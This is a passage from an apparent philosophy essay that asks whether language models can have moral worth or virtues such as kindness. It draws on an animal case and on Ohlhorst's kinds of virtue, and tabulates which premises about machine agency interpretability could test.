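Animal cases also help separate these requirements. In *In Praise of Animals*, Borchert and Dewey tell the story of Scarlett, a cat who kept going back into a burning building until she had brought out all five of her kittens. They start from a view shared by Arpaly and Markovits, that for an act to have moral worth, the agent only has to be moved by what makes it right. Someone who uses this view to credit Huckleberry Finn, who thought he was doing wrong, can't easily deny Scarlett the same credit because she has no concept of right and wrong. Whether to praise her is a separate question, since praise would mean nothing to her.

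On the same view, lacking a concept of rightness wouldn't disqualify a language model. But unlike Scarlett, who plainly cared about her kittens, a model may not care about anything, even if it can write at length about courage. Borchert and Dewey also recommend explaining an animal's behaviour by good reasons whenever the evidence allows it. That would be a poor rule for models, because the evidence from ordinary messages allows such an explanation even for the model that responds only to the word "elderly", and researchers can look inside a model to find out more.

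Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, distinguishes virtues that consist in reliably producing something good from virtues that depend on good motivation. He suggests that a cautious theorist could limit claims about current machines to the first kind, which doesn't require agency. A model could then have a sort of kindness if it reliably recommended help for people who need it. Finding that a need state affects the model's recommendations in many situations would support this claim, because it would give us reason to expect good advice in new cases.

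### Which premises interpretability could test

Evidence about hidden states bears on some of these premises much more than others.

| Premise | What internal evidence could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only follow rules, as Purves and colleagues assume | Whether the advice comes from anything like a rule that a person could state | Whether morality is too complex for rules |
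| Correlations, and not reasons, govern the output (Keshet) | Whether need or wording changes the advice, and whether need guides it suitably | Whether that amounts to taking need as a reason |
| Machines have no firm character | Whether the same state works across cases, roles and further training | How much stability a virtue requires |
| Machines can't regard their actions as their own (Keshet) | Whether a model's reports about its answers depend on the states that produced them | Whether the model is committed to those answers |
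| A model's states mean nothing to the model (Keshet) | Whether the model uses a state as information about need and can misrepresent it | Whether the state means anything from the model's own point of view |
| Machines have no feelings | Whether some state does part of the work of sympathy, such as keeping attention on the neighbour | Whether it feels like anything to be in that state |

For beliefs and desires, the answer depends on the theory. Some philosophers hold that a belief is a state that represents the world and combines with other states to guide action. On that view, finding such a state would count directly against Purves and colleagues. If a desire has to involve pleasure or longing, the same finding would count for much less.

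Ablation and patching are most clearly limited when a virtue requires feeling. Suppose researchers found a state that became active whenever someone was struggling, kept the model's attention on that person, and made the model advise help even when patched into a message about train times. Semler could accept this as part of what acting for a moral reason requires. A virtue ethicist who thinks a generous person must feel sorry for her neighbour would still want to know whether the model felt sorry, and neither ablating nor patching the state would show that.
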